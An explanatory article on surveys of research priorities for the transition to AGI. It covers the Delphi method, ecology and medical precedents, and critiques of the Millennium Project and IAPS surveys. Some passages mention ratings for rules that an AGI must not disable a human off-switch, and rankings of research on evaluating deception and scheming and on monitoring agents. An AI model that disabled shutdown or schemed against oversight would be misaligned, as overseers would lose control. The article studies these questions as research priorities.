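# Surveys that ask which research matters most for the transition to AGI

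## What a research-priority survey is and where the method comes from

A research-priority survey is a questionnaire about which questions or research areas most deserve work. Ecologists, doctors and patient groups have run such surveys for about two decades, and since 2023 several groups have run them on artificial general intelligence (AGI). These groups have asked AI researchers, specialists in other fields and the general public what people should study before AGI arrives.

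AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and note that people now often use the term for various kinds of highly capable AI. They propose making it more precise by comparing systems with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful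 way. Because two survey respondents can give the same answer with quite different machines in mind, each survey uses its own version of the definition, and the versions differ.

People speak of a *transition* because they care about the path to AGI as well as AGI itself. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, an early survey of this kind, describes a move from today's AI to something potentially much more disruptive. The Millennium Project's *Survey on key open questions about AGI* (2023) starts the transition at "artificial narrow intelligence" and treats how to govern it as the subject to study. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for urgency because there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and people cannot always leave the resulting problems for later AI systems to solve. If that is right, the order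 in which researchers take up questions matters a good deal.

### Opinions, forecasts and priorities

Three kinds of questionnaire about AGI are easy to confuse. One is the opinion poll, which measures what people think. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) sent 92 experts a list of 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that labs should assess risks before deployment and bring in outside auditors. A regulator can use these results to see whether a measure has support, but they are very little help in deciding which of the 50 measures to work on first.

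A forecasting survey collects predictions. For example, 231 of 328 experts answered quantitative questions in the autumn of 2023 for Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*. The questions were about the likely progress of human-like general intelligence by 2040, when the answers can be checked.

In a research-priority survey, respondents judge what people should study, and no later event will settle who was right. Their opinions and forecasts influence this judgement but don't determine it. A respondent may think a risk is serious, expect it soon, and still rank research on it near the bottom because the work looks hopeless or enough people are already doing it.

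### Four choices

The organisers of a priority survey have to make four choices. First, they can write the item list (the questions, topics or proposals that respondents will answer, rate or rank) themselves or collect it from other people. Second, they choose who responds, such as an invited panel, a sample of the population or anyone with the link. Third, they choose how to combine the answers, such as by counting votes, averaging scores or holding a discussion until people agree. Fourth, they decide whether respondents see each other's views before giving a final answer.

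The choices affect each other. An open call can bring in a thousand items, which is too many for anyone to weigh carefully, so the first cut has to be crude.

### Delphi

In the 1960s, researchers at RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, studied what participants should see of each other. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a way to draw a reliable consensus from experts with repeated questionnaires. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explained what was wrong with the obvious alternative, a committee. Psychologists had found that the member who talks most tends to sway the group, and that success in swaying it doesn't correlate significantly with competence. Committees also produce a lot of irrelevant talk and favor compromise.

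Delphi has three features meant to counter this. Participants answer privately and anonymously, so nobody can dominate. The organisers control the feedback by sending everyone a summary of the answers between rounds. They also report the group's view as a statistic, usually the median, without pressing for unanimity.

Suppose the question is when a technology will first work. In the first round, everyone names a year. The organisers send back the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and invite revisions. Anyone whose answer falls well outside that range must give reasons. The organisers circulate the reasons, collect counter-arguments, then circulate those and ask for fresh estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires.

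The early evidence that this works was weaker than Delphi's later popularity might suggest. Opinions did converge, and on questions with a known answer the median moved towards the truth more often than not. But in one experiment Dalkey reported, 23 people answered twenty almanac-type questions and revised their answers after feedback, while a control group of 11 answered the same questions twice without feedback. The control group converged about as much on all but two questions and ended up about as accurate, so much of the gain seems to have come from thinking again. Feedback did have some effect, since the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first on all twenty questions, compared with thirteen in the control group. In another test, with ten graduate students, anonymous questionnaires did slightly better than structured discussion, though the students'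 second-round answers were more accurate than their fourth-round ones.

Dalkey conceded that where nobody can confirm the answers, all one can say is that opinions converge. Nobody can confirm which research question matters most, so a Delphi on research priorities can produce agreement without showing that the agreement is better informed than the disagreement it replaced. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, went further and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Delphi remained in use. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, had already imagined experts at consoles with a computer returning the group's response. That is close to today's real-time Delphi, where participants revise their answers as often as they like until a deadline.

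### From a thousand questions to a hundred

In a typical RAND exercise the organisers wrote the questions, but the ecologist William Sutherland began by asking other people for them. He and his collaborators thought British ecologists were not studying what policy makers needed to know. *The identification of 100 ecological questions of high policy relevance* (Sutherland, Armstrong-Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports the results.

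The organisers invited government bodies, conservation charities, lobby groups and universities to send representatives. Twenty-eight policy organisations and ten academic institutions took part, while another twelve organisations neither submitted questions nor attended. Each representative consulted colleagues, and in total at least 654 people took part and produced 1,003 questions, many of them near-duplicates. The organisers sorted these into 61 topic areas and circulated the full list before a two-day workshop in February 2005.

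On the first day, in parallel sessions, the policy specialists went through the topics that interested them and stuck stars on posters. A gold star, worth two points, marked roughly the top tenth of the questions, and a silver star, worth one, marked the next tenth. Questions without a star dropped out, and the participants merged and reworded the rest, which left 188. The academics had no vote. They took notes, pointed out questions that already had answers, and tried to keep the questions worded so that someone could research them.

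On the second day, three subgroups each took a third of the 188 questions and cut their shares to 33, 33 and 34. They worked by consensus and compromise, and according to the published paper, some participating organisations may not endorse some of the questions. The final hundred range from "Why have many woodland birds declined?" to a question about the effect of European farm-subsidy reform on biodiversity. The organisers left them unranked because they thought ranking would push people towards broader questions.

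They still got broad questions, and they considered this preference for general over narrow questions the most striking outcome. Broad questions attract votes from more people, and when a group merges two similar questions, the result is usually broader than either. A question can therefore rank high because competing questions were merged into it.

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed this and later exercises in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (2011), and said that their main change had been to the voting. Participants had originally awarded stars in full view of colleagues, but in some later exercises they scored the questions on their own before the meeting. Scoring in advance did not always shorten the list much. In a global conservation exercise, 761 people supplied 2,291 questions. The organisers asked each participant to keep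 about 5%, but 1,655 questions got at least one vote, and the workshop had to cut those to 258 and then to 100. The organisers also came to prefer mean ranks to mean scores, because ranking gives people who score generously no more influence than those who score low. Their criteria for a good question included that it has a factual answer that does not depend on value judgements, and that a research team could plausibly find that answer. According to Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014), the procedure spread from conservation to agriculture, plant science, mineralogy and forestry.

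### Patients and clinicians

Medicine has its own version of the method. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in "priority setting partnerships", each on one condition or area of care. The first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007, and the health-evidence blog Evidently Cochrane marked the hundredth in 2020.

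A partnership starts with an open survey that asks people what they want research to answer. Specialists merge the replies into standard questions and remove any that existing evidence already answers. In a second survey, respondents choose ten of the remaining questions and sometimes rank them. The 20 to 30 questions with the most support from respondents go to a workshop of 12 to 30 people, who discuss them in small groups and agree on a Top 10. In its guidebook, the James Lind Alliance (2021) advises against asking people to rate each question's importance on a scale, because the scores differ too little to separate the questions.

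The organisers rank the questions separately for patients and clinicians, then add up points for position, so that the two groups count equally however many of each reply. In the partnership on oral and dental health, which had 38 questions, each group's favourite earned 38 points and its least popular earned 1. This rule can place a question that both groups rank fairly high above one that a single group ranks first. For example, a question that patients put first and clinicians put twentieth gets 38 + 19 = 57 points, while one that both groups put tenth gets 29 + 29 = 58.

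More than 2,500 people answered the first survey by the partnership on type 2 diabetes, which yielded 114 questions, and more than 1,500 ranked their top ten in the second. Patients and clinicians disagreed so markedly that the steering group gave up on a combined ranking. It drew instead on the separate top tens of people living with diabetes, their carers and healthcare professionals, which gave 23 questions, and added one more from the top ten of black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents. *Top ten research priorities for type 2 diabetes*, from the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, reports that the key priority to emerge from those 24 was curing the disease or putting it into remission. The alliance acknowledges in its guidebook that the final choice is partly subjective and that different participants at another time might have chosen a different list.

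Even so, asking patients and clinicians turned up topics that researchers were neglecting. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with samples of registered British trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Some of the gap may come from the registry, which consists mostly of clinical trials and can miss other kinds of research on non-drug treatments. But in the asthma partnership, patients were keen on breathing exercises, a subject that a leading respiratory researcher said would never have come up otherwise, and a trial followed.

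### Lists without a survey

People can list important research questions without running a survey. The mathematician David Hilbert drew up the most famous such list, which Sutherland and colleagues cite as a model of one that shaped research. In AI, the research group AI Impacts (2020) published the questions it considered most important under seven headings, including when human-level AI will arrive, how abruptly, and what society will look like afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a longer list in 2022. For each question, he explained how an answer would be useful, how he would approach it and who was already working on it. One question was how hard it will be to align AI, meaning to make it act as people intend. He knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce work on this question that would substantially change readers' minds.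 He mentioned surveying people as one way to study it, but was not very optimistic about that approach on its own.

Lists like Karnofsky's have two advantages. They include their reasoning, so a reader can disagree with a particular step, and no committee has broadened the questions to please everyone. However, some of the AI Impacts questions would fail Sutherland's test. "Will humans flourish?", for example, depends on value judgements.

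A survey is supposed to turn up items that one person would not have thought of, as with the breathing exercises. It should also show how widely people share a priority and where groups disagree, which one person's list cannot do. Neither benefit is guaranteed. Dalkey pointed out that a group has at least as much information as any of its members, and also at least as much misinformation. A survey's value therefore depends heavily on whether the respondents know something the organisers don't. Patients know what it is like to live with a disease, and civil servants know which decisions they face. Nobody has yet lived through a transition to AGI, so it is much less clear whom to ask.

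## Expert interviews followed by a real-time Delphi: the Millennium Project study

The Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, D.C., with some 70 member groups around the world, sought out specialists twice for its study of the transition to AGI. In Phase 1 it gathered the views of 55 prominent people on a list of open questions about AGI. In Phase 2 it asked a larger and more mixed panel to rate proposed rules. In Phase 3 five authors used the results to write scenarios. The study is partly an example of a survey drifting from its original subject, since it began with questions and moved on to rules.

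### Fifty-five views, about 25 interviews

A steering committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, then wrote 22 questions. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the Phase 1 report, groups them under four headings: how AGI might emerge, values, governance and control. They range from broad questions, such as how to achieve alignment, to narrow ones, such as how quantum computing will affect the control of AGI. A few already contain part of an answer. Question 17, for example, presupposes that audits of an AGI would have to be continuous and leaves open only how they should deal with values.

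The report defines AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems about as well as people can, or better. Few definitions require a system to edit its own code. The project left that condition out of its Phase 2 invitation, then restored it in the Phase 2 report.

The 55 people came from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. They include Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and six are anonymous. According to the report, the project invited people to address only the questions they preferred. It interviewed some, received written answers from others, and collected statements the rest had already made online. The report doesn't say how many fell into each group, but the slides for The Millennium Project's *Planning Committee Meeting* (2023) give a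 rough split, saying the project "interviewed about 25" people and "documented another 30". Yet the next slide lists all 55 under the heading "Given 22 Questions".

More than half of the 55, then, were not actually surveyed. Someone quoted from a YouTube talk could not decline a question, object to its premise or reply that something else matters more, because the project's staff picked the passage and decided which question it answered. If a name is missing under the question on quantum computing, a reader cannot tell whether that person thought the question unimportant or never saw it. It therefore makes no sense to calculate what share of the 55 held a given view. In the list of names, only Altman's entry identifies a second-hand source ("via YouTube and OpenAI Blog"). ChatGPT has an answer under question 21 but is not on the list.

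The project's descriptions became less careful over time. In its Phase 1 press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), The Millennium Project referred to "interviews and collected insights". By April 2024 it said it had submitted the questions to 55 experts, and in an August 2026 press release it described the material as "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers" (The Millennium Project, 2026). The publisher's page for Glenn (2025), *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a book by the project's chief executive, advertises the views of Musk, Altman and Gates on "22 critical questions".

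Phase 1 is better read as an anthology arranged by question, and it is useful because it puts disagreements next to each other. Hinton thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less and would not rule out five. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at scale. Asked how to prevent an arms race, Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute wanted binding agreements and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ben Goertzel, who runs the decentralized AI network SingularityNET, expected governments to sign such treaties and then not obey them. A researcher looking for a topic could reasonably start from one of these disagreements.

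### Seven answers to question 22

The last question, about which additional issues or questions need attention if AGI is to turn out well, comes closest to a research-priority survey question. The report prints seven answers, which have almost nothing in common.

Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at the UN's crime and justice research institute, asked how to get corporations to help negotiate and then create a new international organization. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington asked how AI will change ethics, since the printing press and the contraceptive pill both changed people's values. Dale Moore, a consultant to the US Department of Defense, asked what role humanity would have in a world driven by AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for Phase 1, thought the urgent question was how to bring about a pause in developing models beyond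 GPT-4. He saw a trade-off between sophisticated criteria for what developers must not do and a cruder limit that inspectors can measure, such as a cap on the number of computing operations that go into a model.

The longest answer came from an anonymous former OECD official, who asked what would happen if researchers concluded that nobody could guarantee a safe superintelligence. The official thought a moratorium of 10 to 20 years would probably become necessary. Because the means of building one would keep spreading, governments might then have to take away more and more computing power, at worst almost all of it. The official described working out how people could live well after that as "necessary but neglected homework".

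The other two answers are more positions than questions. The science-fiction author Karl Schroeder urged a "posthumanist" outlook that considers the interests of animals, nature and possibly AI. Goertzel wanted more money for decentralized AGI because he thought ownership would matter more than regulation.

At least three of the seven questions (Beridze's, Domingos's and the official's) could each keep a research group busy for years. But the project never asked anyone to compare them, so we can't know whether the other 48 experts would have found the official's question urgent or absurd.

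### How the real-time Delphi worked

Theodore Gordon, a co-founder of the Millennium Project, developed the real-time Delphi, which eliminates the wait between rounds. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) reported that it produced information about as rich as the slower, round-based method did.

In Phase 2, participants logged in with an email address and access code, answered a few questions about themselves, and chose which of twelve questions to answer. Each of the first six listed proposals to score from 0 to 10, with room for comments. The next five each described a model of global governance and asked how effective it would be, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The twelfth invited participants to describe a model of their own.

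According to the Millennium Project, the software in a real-time Delphi adds each new answer to the group's results immediately. Participants who return see their own answers beside the group's latest ones, and can read other people's comments and revise their answers. In its invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), the Millennium Project promised that names would not appear beside answers unless people signed their comments.

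Dropping the rounds saves months, but what participants see depends on when they log in. Someone who answers in the first week and doesn't return sees only a few early scores and misses any later counter-argument, even the best one.

A medical trial gives some idea of how much this matters. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 parents, clinicians and researchers to a real-time Delphi or a three-round one. Both groups rated 92 outcomes that trials of treatments for a newborn brain condition might measure. In the real-time group, 83% finished, compared with 54% in the three-round group. The groups prioritized 26 outcomes differently. Most real-time participants never changed a score after seeing the group's scores. Among those who did, later recruits tended to finish closer to the group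 average than earlier ones. Quirke and colleagues still favored the real-time version, because so many people dropped out between rounds and those who stayed changed their scores little.

If AGI specialists behave like the people in that trial, a real-time Delphi is mostly an ordinary survey that also collects comments. The Millennium Project published only final percentages and didn't report how many people returned to the survey or revised their answers, so the effect of the feedback on its results is unknown.

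### Who answered

The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to the Phase 2 report, The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. The report gives 113 as the number who looked without answering, although 338 minus 229 is 109. Later pages, including The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, state that 335 participants assessed the proposals, but about a third of those who signed in answered no questions. The publisher of Glenn's book says the panel came from 47 countries.

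Participants gave 2,109 answers, including both ratings and text. If an "answer" means a reply to one of the twelve numbered questions, the average is about 176 per question, which fits the 179 to 190 people who rated each governance model. The report doesn't give the number of people who rated each individual proposal.

This time the project wanted participants besides AI specialists, because it believed trusted global governance would also need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. It recruited through its member groups and other contacts, and posted the invitation with the access code on its public website. About 39% of participants were from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men.

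The participant list, which suggests how the invitations spread, includes many futurists, at least two science-fiction authors, and five people from LKS, a company in Spain's Basque Country. It also includes four of the nine members of the project's AGI team, among them Glenn and Gordon. Only a handful of the original 55 appear, including Russell and Schroeder. In Phase 2, therefore, a largely new group judged proposals drawn from the first group's views, and the first group had little chance to object to how the project had used those views.

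### Ranking by top-box share

The project ranked its proposals by top-box share, here the percentage of respondents who gave a 9 or a 10. The first question asked which design concepts a UN agency for AGI should include when it certifies national licensing systems. The ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules came first, with 70%. Compliance with a possible UN convention got 57%, and the agility to adapt to changes in AGI got 56%. Software embedded in every AGI for continuous real-time auditing came last, with 29%. The project had assumed this kind of audit in question 17 of Phase 1.

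Those two figures are the highest and lowest for the first question only. Across all 41 proposals, the highest score was 75%, for a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. The lowest was 28%, for the suggestion that the UN agency learn from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The questionnaire named those treaties only by their initials, which may have lowered that proposal's score.

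Top-box share is easy to understand, and it separates items that nearly everyone considers fairly important, but it treats an 8 the same as a 0. If everyone gives a proposal an 8, its top-box share is 0% and its mean is 8. If half the panel gives another proposal a 10 and the other half gives it a 0, its top-box share is 50% and its mean is 5. Which proposal should rank higher depends on whether the organizers are looking for enthusiasm or broad acceptance.

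The comments suggest that participants used different criteria for their scores. One liked governance software inside every AGI but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. A commenter on another list doubted that AI could learn to distinguish how people act from how they should act, but gave that a 7 in the hope that people would strive for it. The same commenter gave a 10 to watching for early signs of superintelligence, mostly to make discussion of the subject more likely. So the ratings mix how desirable a rule is, how feasible it is, and what the rater hopes the published score will achieve.

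There are other reasons not to rely on small gaps. The rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI, and never as a person, got 74%. Two questions later, a rule that output must be labeled as generated by an AGI got 60%. The rules differ a little, but the 14-point gap is probably partly due to wording, position or who was still answering. In the sixth list, 31% gave a 9 or 10 to "Others", an item with no content, which put it ahead of three real proposals.

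The ranking also had little influence on the recommendations. The report's executive summary lists proposals for developers, governments, the UN and users without their scores. Embedded auditing software is on the list for developers. The first recommendation for the UN, to learn from the weapons treaties, ranked last of all 41 proposals.

### Five models, almost level

For the five governance models, the project combined the "very high" and "high" ratings. It also published the full counts, so the models can be ranked in other ways. The last two columns of this table come from those counts, with the mean calculated on a scale from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high").

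| Governance model | Rated high or very high, as reported | Number of raters | Rated low or very low | Mean, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and other groups, working with narrow AI systems | 51% | 179 | 20% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks left to other UN and trade bodies | 47% | 184 | 24% | 3.29 |
| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 187 | 25% | 3.26 |
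| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centers | 42% | 180 | 36% | 3.07 |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 190 | 26% | 3.16 |

Even if the 229 people were a random sample of some larger group of specialists, these results would still have sampling error. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near 50%, that is about 6.5 percentage points either way with 229 people, and about 7.3 with the roughly 180 who rated each model. The gaps between neighboring models in the table are 4, 2, 3 and 1 points, so the data cannot establish their order.

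Even the first and last models are hard to separate. Of 179 people, 90 (50.3%) favored the leading model; the reported 51% comes from adding two rounded figures. One fewer favorable rating would have put it below half. The actual gap between the first and last models is therefore about 9 points, and for two separate samples of this size, a difference needs to be about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance. Much the same people rated both models, so the threshold may be somewhat lower, but calculating it would require the individual answers.

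The sample was not random, however, and the formula doesn't account for error from self-selection. People who spend an afternoon on a questionnaire about a UN agency for AGI probably differ from those who decline. The 6 or 7 points are best treated as the smallest reasonable estimate of the uncertainty.

The chip centers, which Yudkowsky had suggested, divided people more than anything else on the list, though the ranking doesn't show it. In the counts, 36% rated them low or very low, ten percentage points more than for any other model. By mean score, they drop from fourth place to fifth.

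The organizers had also favored the winning model in print before Phase 2, which may have influenced participants. The appendix to the Phase 1 report lists possible models, with comments, drawn from The Millennium Project's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper that Glenn wrote for the European Commission. The comments describe a model like International Atomic Energy Agency or World Trade Organization oversight as probably too static. They describe a "TransInstitution", the project's term for a body with many kinds of stakeholder, as one that "could be the most effective", though also the hardest to establish. The invitation to Phase 2 linked to that report, but it isn't known how many participants read the appendix. The organizers also wrote the list on which this model came first.

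### From open questions to proposed rules

In Phase 2, the Delphi panel rated 41 candidate rules and five institutions. The project had said in its Phase 1 report that the Delphi would assess "the most important unresolved questions regarding AGI management", which would have made it a research-priority survey. The project chose rules and institutions instead because it hoped the results would help people write national legislation and UN agreements, and legislators need proposals more than open problems.

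Phase 1 included the questions of how to achieve alignment and how best to manage if it proves impossible. Phase 2 replaced these with a proposed requirement that developers prove their system's alignment with international principles, which 50% rated 9 or 10. The rating scale gave participants no way to indicate that such a proof might be impossible, but some raised the problem in comments. One found it hard to see what would count as proof of alignment, since people cannot establish it even with each other. Another wrote that "safety" was too vague to prove and suggested starting with a few clear prohibitions. Others asked who would carry out the audits and how a civilian agency could restrain the military. These are good research questions, but participants raised them as comments on the proposed rules, so nobody rated them.

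Phase 2 dropped other Phase 1 questions entirely. None of the 41 proposals deals with whether AGIs should have rights, or with the chance that attempts to govern AGI could backfire. Of the seven answers to question 22, only Goertzel's clearly reappears in Phase 2, as the decentralized model, which cites his own network as an example. Tallinn's limit on computing is at most loosely related to the chip centers, and the former OECD official's homework does not appear.

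The wording also limited how participants could disagree. All six lists concerned nonmilitary AGI, and four assumed a UN agency that certifies national licenses. A participant who expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research could say so only in a comment. The same was true for the participant who trusted private competition more than public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators. The percentages also don't show whether participants who gave a licensing rule a low score thought the rule was badly designed or that licensing itself was a mistake.

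By June 2024 the study was being used for advocacy. The first item under "What is needed now?" in The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governaning AGI* (2024) is draft text to authorize a national licensing system for AGI. In the Delphi, 39% of respondents had given national licensing procedures a 9 or 10, the third-lowest share of the seven items listed. The study also led to Glenn's invitation to chair an expert panel on AGI for the UN General Assembly's Council of Presidents.

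### Five scenarios to 2035

Phase 3 started in July 2024, when The Millennium Project (2024) announced first drafts of five scenarios that run to 2035 and range from failure to success. Glenn, Goertzel, José Cordeiro, Mariana Todorova and David Wood wrote them. All except Goertzel belonged to the nine-person AGI team behind Phase 1, and Goertzel was one of the 55. Because the writers had been close to the study from the start, the scenarios should not be counted as a third round of opinion.

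Scenarios can still test a rule in a way that ratings cannot, by following it through a sequence of events. A month before the announcement, Wood published a scenario about failed governance, *dateline 1st january 2036* (2024), on his blog. In it, a coalition of safety advocates collects signatures on pledges that independent bodies will audit new systems before release and that developers will keep working on tamper-proof remote shutdown. Both pledges resemble proposals that more than half of the Delphi panel scored 9 or 10. Politicians sign half-heartedly, secretive organizations with far more money stay outside the agreement, and one of them wins the race to superintelligence. If this sequence is plausible, there is reason to study how to detect secret projects, a topic that readers would not have found in the Delphi's scores for shutdown switches.

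The project's overview page long described the five scenarios as in peer review. On 15 August 2026 the Millennium Project released them, together with the material from the first two phases, in a 169-page report. The project has since added public conversations on the opinion-mapping platform Polis to its methods, but the expert ratings in the report date from the last weeks of 2023.

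## Rating a long list of research areas for importance and tractability

In the winter of 2024–25, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked specialists to rate areas of technical research on importance (how much solving the problem would help) and tractability (how far $10 million would go towards solving it). O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used the answers to rank 76 areas in *Expert Survey*. They had AGI in mind and quoted heads of AI companies who expected it within a few years, but they did not define AGI in the questionnaire or ask about it.

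### Where the 105 areas came from

O'Brien and colleagues compiled the list of research areas themselves. They drew most of it from Usman Anwar and colleagues' 2024 review of open problems in making large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) safe, and consulted a few other overviews. They included only technical work that acted on the model or its immediate surroundings, including the building that houses the computers, so they left out governance. In October and November 2024 they reviewed the draft individually with about 15 experts, who proposed additions, cuts and rewordings, and in December they tested the questionnaire on a small group. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories.

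IAPS acknowledges that it relied on its own judgment in revising the list and may have biased it. The items vary widely in scope. "Explainability" covers every method of finding out why a model gave a particular answer, while another item covers only chips that compute on encrypted data. Sutherland's ecologists had found that broad questions attract more votes, but IAPS did not correct for this. Respondents suggested 16 directions missing from the list, but nobody scored them.

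Respondents rated an area by how much they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact of more than $10 billion. The tractability statement was that an additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

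O'Brien and colleagues chose concrete thresholds so that people from different fields would have the same thing in mind, and they note that nuclear regulators do something similar. But a threshold of 100 deaths puts an accident the size of an airliner crash in the same class as the end of civilization, and respondents who worry mainly about the latter had no way to show it. The scale also measures agreement, not the size of the benefit. Someone sure that an area would reduce the risk modestly but significantly should answer 5, and so should someone who expects it to remove most of the risk.

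### Who rated what

The organizers invited the first authors of the papers they had picked as examples of each area, along with some co-authors and other specialists. They wrote to 470 people in December 2024, then to another 45 in February 2025 to fill categories that had drawn few answers. Of these 515 people, 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area. Of the 43 who also answered the questions about themselves, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one had a government as their main affiliation.

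Each category took about ten minutes, so answering all 20 would have taken more than three hours. IAPS instead asked people to choose the categories that matched their expertise, and let them skip any area or answer "don't know". This was sensible, since a specialist in chip security has no special insight into fairness, but it meant that a different small group judged each category. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each, or an average of 5.2 per area. No area had more than 16 raters. Of the 76 areas in the ranking, 29 had importance ratings from only three or four people.

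People who choose to rate a category probably already think it matters, and the survey's opening page told them that their answers would help guide funding. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having respondents rate only their own field would at least spread this bias evenly. That works only if respondents in every field inflate their scores by the same amount, which the researchers could not check because the survey was anonymous. Not all respondents rated their own field highly. The three who rated the theory of deep learning gave its four areas average importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67.

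### The promise score

To get a single ranking from two sets of ratings, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the averages:

promise score = mean importance × mean tractability

The maximum promise score is 25. The top-ranked area was "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which means forecasting what new abilities models will acquire as they grow. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5, and the four who rated its tractability gave it an average of 4.25. Its promise score is 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25.

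If one of those three people had rated the area's importance 4, its mean importance would be 4.67, its promise score would be 19.83, and it would fall to third place. If the same person had answered 3, the score would be 18.42 and the area would be sixth. With three raters, a one-point change in one importance rating moves this score by about 1.4, and the gap between first and tenth place is only 3.25. In the area with 16 raters, the same change would move the score by 0.27.

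That area, on detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, came sixth with 18.59. It is also one of the few for which O'Brien and colleagues published variances, so we can estimate a margin of error. If we treat the two ratings as independent, the standard error of a promise score is roughly

√(*T*² × *s*²ᵢ/*n*ᵢ + *I*² × *s*²ₜ/*n*ₜ)

where *I* and *T* are the mean importance and tractability, *s*²ᵢ and *s*²ₜ are the variances of the two sets of ratings, and *n*ᵢ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of raters. With variances of 0.38 and 0.20 and 16 raters for each question, this comes to about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about 17 to 20, which takes in every score from fourth place to fifteenth. And this was the area with the most raters and the closest agreement.

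Health researchers have studied how many raters a stable ranking needs. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) repeatedly drew random samples from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. A sample of 15 experts typically reproduced 12 of the full group's top 20 ideas, where chance would produce about two. The overlap rose to 15 out of 20 with about 55 experts and then more or less levelled off. In the same tradition, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* used 42 experts and gave 95% confidence intervals for its scores, which IAPS did not do. Four ratings can't reliably separate third place from ninth, although four people who work on a problem may well know more about it than fifty who don't.

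Multiplying two averages also gives a different result from averaging each person's product. Say one respondent gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, while another gives it 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, so the promise score is 9, although each person's own product is only 5. If one respondent gives 5 and 5 and the other 1 and 1, the promise score is still 9, but the average product is 13. In general, when everyone answers both questions,

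mean of products = product of means + covariance

The covariance is positive when the people who think an area important also tend to think it tractable.

IAPS wanted its shortlist to contain areas that averaged at least 4.0 for both importance and tractability. Because it averaged the two questions separately, an area that one person rates 5 and 3 and another rates 3 and 5 would qualify, even though neither thinks it is both important and tractable. However, this method can also use answers from people who rated an area on only one question, as at least one person did for the top area. The published tables contain only averages, so readers can't recalculate the ranking from each person's pair of ratings.

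### Evaluations near the top, learning theory near the bottom

Tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second (20.22). Tests for deception, scheming and similar abilities came next (20.19), followed by tools for monitoring AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own (19.70), and tests of hacking ability (19.13). O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as being about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. One respondent was concerned that research into forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might also help developers create them.

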